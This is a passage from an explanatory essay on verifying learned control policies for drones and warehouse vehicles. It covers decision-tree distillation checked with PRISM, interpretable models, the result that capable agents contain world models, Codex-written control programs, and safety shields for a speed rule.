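*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) takes the procedure as far as verification. In the main experiment, five simulated drones search a grid of 20 by 20 squares for three targets and send each other messages. The researchers copied each drone's network into a decision tree with about 1,800 questions, which chose the same action as the network in 97.9 per cent of new situations. They translated the trees into the language of PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities for systems that move at random among a finite list of states. PRISM took 52 minutes to check 18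 properties and found that 16 met their thresholds. The probability of a collision during an episode of 200 steps was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent.

This result is about the trees, and the drones in the experiment fly with the networks. If a tree and its network disagree in a fraction ε of situations, and an episode lasts H steps, Farooq and Iqbal can prove only that

P(collision with the network) ≤ P(collision with the tree) + H · ε

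With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the right-hand side is about 4.2, or 420 per cent, so, as they point out, the bound is useless. They therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2 per cent of them. This is good evidence, but it comes from sampling, and an operator could have collected it without a tree.

An operator who wants the verification to apply should run the tree itself and accept its lower performance. According to PRISM, drones flown by the trees find all three targets in time in 43.8 per cent of episodes, while the networks managed 48.2 per cent in simulation. Even then, the calculation isn't a strict proof, because it replaces the behaviour of neighbouring drones with statistics from 1,000 recorded episodes. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal estimate that errors in these statistics could add up to 1.68 percentage points in the worst case. They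 write that this leaves the total well below the limit of 1 per cent, but 1.68 points alone exceeds that limit.

The trees also needed a lot of help from the researchers. Agreement was 78.2 per cent when the trees used only the 14 numbers each drone observes, such as its position and speed. It rose to 97.9 per cent when the trees could choose from 50 quantities that Farooq and Iqbal had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. Drones that exchanged lists of continuous numbers instead of fixed codes were harder to copy, with agreement of about 85 per cent. This suggests that fitting a tree to the vehicle's latent state would also be hard.

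### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should use readable models from the start instead of explaining a black box afterwards. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), she holds that a readable model can generally be about as accurate as an opaque one but takes expert work to build. The drones fit this description well, since the designed quantities closed most of the gap between the tree and the network.

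For many problems, a large number of different models fit the data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, and it is one reason to expect accurate simple models, because a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives an example from credit scoring. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac, found that models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data, and that making them more complex didn't help.

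Other evidence suggests that readable models are only slightly less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and the readable model 0.900, meaning that they ranked a positive case above a negative one 91.7 and 90.0 per cent of the time. The paper leans towards using the black box and explaining it, but it also reports that a coding mistake during development inverted every local explanation until the researchers noticed and added an automatic test. A readable model has no separate explanation that can go wrong in this way. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were also only slightly less accurate.

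For tables of data, readable models therefore seem to lose little accuracy, and sometimes none. Control from images is a much harder test of Rudin's argument, because a single pixel, unlike a column in a credit file, has no meaning on its own. A decision tree could test whether the red value of pixel 9,312 is above 120. Anyone can read that test, but the result doesn't tell them whether the image shows a person. Kohler and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their Atari policies lists of objects and positions instead of images.

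The walking robots lost half their reward although their inputs were meaningful numbers. A good small tree might still exist, since the usual algorithms choose a tree's questions one at a time, never revise them, and so could miss it. *SPOT* (2025) notes that such algorithms can do arbitrarily badly, and that Rudin called finding the best sparse trees and similar models the foremost challenge in the field. Finding the best tree is even harder in control than in classification, because each change to the tree also changes the situations the agent gets into. The losses in the table therefore reflect current methods, and better methods may reduce them. These experiments provide no comparable figure for camera images, because none of the trees had to find anything in a picture.

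### A small controller behind a large encoder

An engineer can have a small controller read the latent state instead of pixels, as in the 2018 car-racing agent, whose controller had 867 parameters. Such a controller is easy to verify, but verifying it proves little about how the vehicle will behave.

Suppose the controller commands at most 0.5 m/s whenever the 17th number in the latent state is above 0.3. The proof takes one line. But the operator's rule concerns people, so the encoder would also have to produce a 17th number above 0.3 for every image with a person within 2 m. Proving that means verifying the encoder, which has millions of parameters. If the encoder produces 0.1 for a worker in a dark jacket, the vehicle drives past at full speed even though the proof about the controller is correct.

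A simple controller does limit how much damage small encoder errors can do. If its command is a weighted sum of the latent numbers, and each number is off by at most e, then the command is off by at most

e · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the weights add up to 4 and e is 0.05, the command is off by at most 0.2 m/s. The engineer could then prove a limit of 0.3 m/s for the correct latent states, which would guarantee a limit of 0.5 m/s for the real ones. Someone still has to establish that e holds for every image the camera might produce.

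### What a capable policy has to contain

Replacing the planner with a policy also doesn't necessarily remove the world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that one can reconstruct a model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently capable policy, even if the policy's builder never trained a world model.

The agent in their theorem receives a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the loading bay and then the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the probability that a certain action leads from one given state to another, a fixed procedure can then recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

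√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The procedure gives the agent either-or goals and records which option it chooses. For example, to find out how often the wheels slip on a painted floor, an auditor could ask the agent to cross the floor 100 times and either slip at most k times or slip more than k times, with a different first action for each option. A competent agent chooses the likelier option. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 20, the chance of slipping is about 20 per cent. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the theorem limits the error in this figure to 6 percentage points.

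The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. The agent also has to observe the complete state, have at least two actions, and always make the same choice in the same situation. It only has to be competent at a small set of goals, because the proof uses only n goals.

Short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only what happens right after their first action, are an exception. Even perfect behaviour from such an agent reveals nothing about the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could recover them. An agent needs a world model only when it has to reach several subgoals over many steps.

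They also tested the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals, so the conditions may be stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

The result allows small policies that do narrow jobs. The theorem doesn't apply to the warehouse vehicle, which has one kind of task and can't see behind racks. A controller that only decides whether to brake now may fall under the exception. But the theorem rules out a tiny policy that can carry out any long instruction in a complicated environment. One fixed procedure turns the policy into a world model, so the policy's description can't be much shorter than that of the simplest model with the same accuracy. Distilling such an agent therefore couldn't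 remove its world model, though it might hide it.

The error limit is also weakest for rare events, where an auditor needs it most. If somebody steps out from behind a rack in one in 10,000 passes, the limit for the same agent is 0.0015, which is 15 times the probability itself. The agent could therefore satisfy every condition without having learned anything about such people. The limit would fall below one in 10,000 only if the agent were competent at goals with more than 22,000 subgoals.

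Richens and colleagues think the procedure could help safety work, because an auditor could use it to extract a world model from a capable agent without access to the agent's parameters. This would be useful, but a model of how the environment behaves doesn't show whether the agent plans with that knowledge. The model extracted in the test environment is also only a table of 2,000 probabilities, and a warehouse has too many states to list in this way.

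### World models written as code

If the agent needs a world model anyway, an engineer might prefer one that people can read. One line of code is nearly enough for the vehicle's own motion, since the new position is the old one plus the speed times a tenth of a second. A reviewer can check this line, and a verifier can work with it far more easily than with a network.

WorldCoder uses a language model to write such a program from an agent's experience and then plans with it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, start with an existing world model, the source code of a simulator. They give it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra. Codex reads the simulator, writes a control program, tests it and revises it. The finished program runs without the language model.

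On 15 of 16 tasks, the programs did better than networks trained without a world model, and they often needed far less practice. In a grid game where the agent has to find a key and open a door, Codex reached the target after 1,789 steps on average, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3. DreamerV3 was better at making a two-legged robot walk. In further experiments, Codex and the learning methods worked only from recorded data. The table compares the programs' average scores with those of the best learning method in each group.

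| Group of tasks | Programs | Best learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions in a grid world (per cent solved) | 99.3 | 65.3 |
| Steering a ball through mazes | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Steering a four-legged robot through mazes | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Running, hopping and walking robots | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Tasks with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

The programs fall behind on tasks that require precise, continuous movements, including the two robot tasks on which decision trees lost half their reward.

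Many of the programs are easy to inspect. In one battle game, a unit retreats when certain enemies come closer than 2.8 map units, and a reviewer can ask why the threshold is 2.8. When the walking robot kept falling over, Codex lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22, and anyone can see that change in the code. But not every program is readable. For one of the running robots, Codex used kernel regression, which calculates each action from how similar the robot's current state is to recorded examples. A person would find this about as hard to follow as a small network.

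The programs can also be brittle. With a view of 7 by 7 squares, they solved four grid games every time. When the view was reduced to 5 by 5, their success rate fell to between 0 and 1 per cent. One revision by Codex brought it back to nearly 100 per cent.

The readable world model wasn't always necessary. Without access to the source code, Codex did better on 3 of the 16 tasks, equally well on 5 and worse on 8, often by a small margin. The code helped most in the kitchen when the data contained few successful examples, raising the score from 40.9 to 96.2.

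The main limitation for the warehouse operator is that these experiments used the simulator itself as the world model, so the model was exactly right. Nobody has an exact simulator of how warehouse workers behave. A program of this kind also works with positions and speeds, so another component has to find the people in the camera image.

Delgrange proposes having a language model write the missing program from observations. A verifier checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples, which the language model uses to revise it. If someone blocks a corridor, the agent can get a new program after a few interactions instead of retraining. Delgrange reports no experiments with this loop. The verifier checks the program only against the specification, not the warehouse, so a program in which nobody ever turns round could pass. An operator would still have to test the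 program's predictions on recordings.

*Research Agenda*, a proposal for building standalone world models, is far more ambitious. Its author wants to write a very powerful world model entirely in symbols that people can learn to read, with about as much effort as it takes to understand a vast codebase and learn new physics from a textbook. The author would compress a large amount of data into the shortest possible description, measured in a readable language such as Python. A neural network would make a long description because each parameter adds to the length, so the author expects the shortest one to consist of simple definitions that build on one another.

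The author anticipates two objections. The first is that any advanced world model has to be messy. The author replies that people understand their own world models by breaking them into parts, so a readable one must be possible. The second is that symbolic methods have a long record of failure. The author blames this on using symbols during learning, and would allow any learning process that produces a symbolic result.

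The reply about people is the weaker one, because people often can't say how they recognise a face or keep their balance. Short programs can also be very hard to read, which the author partly concedes. Even a program a hundredth the size of the vehicle's network would still have about 200,000 lines. The proposal has no results yet, and the author describes one of its three subproblems as almost untouched.

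### A shield for the speed rule

A shield leaves the large model unchanged. It sits between the planner and the motors and lets a command through only if the vehicle could still obey the rule afterwards.

Suppose the operator raises the vehicle's top speed to 2 m/s and fits stronger brakes, which slow it by 2 m/s every second. The shield gets the distance to the nearest person from the ceiling scanners, and up to 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes respond. The person walks straight towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s. The vehicle must slow to 0.5 m/s by the time the person is 2 m away.

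During the delay, the vehicle covers 0.4 m and the person 0.3 m. Slowing from 2 to 0.5 m/s takes another 0.75 seconds, in which the vehicle covers 0.94 m and the person 1.12 m. Adding the 2 m from the rule gives about 4.8 m, the distance at which the vehicle must begin to slow down. A complete stop just before contact would take only 3.2 m, so the speed rule is the stricter requirement.

For any speed v of at least 0.5 m/s, with walking speed u, delay τ and braking b, the distance is

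D(v) = 2 + (v + u) · τ + (v² − 0.25) / (2b) + u · (v − 0.5) / b

Ten times a second, the shield calculates where the vehicle and the person could be at the next check if it let the planner's command through. If the distance between them could then be less than D(v), the shield brakes instead. A vehicle that starts far enough away therefore either stays far enough away or brakes in time. This proof fits on one page and doesn't depend on the world model, so the builder can retrain the model every night without redoing the proof.

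The guarantee now depends on the engineer's assumptions about the scanners, the brakes and walking speed. The table shows how the necessary distance changes when one of these assumptions is too optimistic.

| Change in the assumptions | Slowing must begin at |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 m |
| The scanner reads 30 cm too far | 5.1 m |
| The brakes take 0.5 s to respond | 5.8 m |
| The person runs at 3 m/s | 6.2 m |
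| A wet floor halves the braking | 6.8 m |
| All four at once | 11.2 m |

If somebody runs at 3 m/s and the shield still uses 4.8 m, the vehicle is moving at about 1.2 m/s when the distance reaches 2 m. The shield must also treat a missing scanner reading as a nearby person, or a broken cable would switch off the protection. Engineers can test all of this without understanding a neural network, for example by measuring the braking distance on a wet floor and checking the scanners against a tape measure.

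The guarantee makes the vehicle take longer to do its work. If the person is standing still, the vehicle could wait until it is 3.3 m away before slowing down, but the shield has to slow it sooner in case the person moves. A shield set to 11.2 m would protect people even in the worst combination in the table, but in a busy warehouse it would keep the vehicle moving very slowly for most of the day.

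The engineer should make the planner take the shield into account, for example by having it discard plans that the shield would stop. Otherwise the planner will keep comparing plans that the vehicle can't carry out. The log of the shield's interventions is also valuable, because each entry is a case in which the planner chose a command that might have broken the rule. The operator can collect these cases without putting anyone at risk.

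### Shields that depend on learned models

In a building without ceiling scanners, the shield may have to find people with a camera, which requires a trained detector. The guarantee then depends on a neural network again. The detector may be much smaller than the world model, but both can fail at the same time.

Suppose the planner alone would break the rule on one approach in 100, and the detector misses the person on one in 1,000. If these failures were independent, the vehicle would break the rule on one approach in 100,000. But if the planner drives too fast because it doesn't recognise workers in dark jackets, and the detector misses the same workers, the rate can be as high as one in 1,000. An engineer can reduce this overlap more by using a different type of sensor than by training a second network on the same images.

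Other shields need a model to predict what will happen after a command. The braking formula is such a model, and it works because it only has to cover two moving objects with known top speeds. Delgrange reviews more general shields and related methods that train a network to certify safety. He concludes that these methods assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, require fully known, differentiable dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. If the shield used the vehicle's own world model for its predictions, it would inherit the errors it is supposed to catch. Adding a margin from conformal prediction would help only on average.

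Delgrange prefers to start with safe policy improvement, which keeps every world model consistent with the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. When the data include little about a part of the warehouse, these models make different predictions about it, and the method rejects policies that rely on that part. So far, the method needs a great deal of data and works only for problems with a manageable list of states. Farooq and Iqbal, whose trees have such a list, still recommend monitoring the drones in operation, because their results assume that the drones start from random positions.

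### Requirements that fit no simple rule

The speed rule suits a shield because scanners can measure the distance at any moment and braking is nearly always safe. Many other requirements lack one or both of these features.

Braking isn't safe if a forklift is following closely. The engineer can add a rule about forklifts, but the two rules may conflict when there is a person in front and a forklift behind. The shield then has no permitted command left, so the engineer has to prove that the vehicle never gets into that situation or decide which rule takes priority. Shields can also block each other. Two vehicles that meet in a narrow aisle may both wait forever without breaking any speed limit. Farooq and Iqbal count deadlock among their safety properties for this reason or a similar one, and PRISM gave it a probability of 0.8 per cent per episode.

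Other requirements depend on things that no sensor measures at the time. The operator doesn't want the vehicle to leave a pallet where somebody will trip over it an hour later, but whether anybody trips depends on who walks past and what they are carrying. The vehicle may also misread an order and deliver the wrong goods without issuing any command that a shield would stop. To catch that error, the shield would need to interpret the order as well as the planner does, so it would no longer be a small component.
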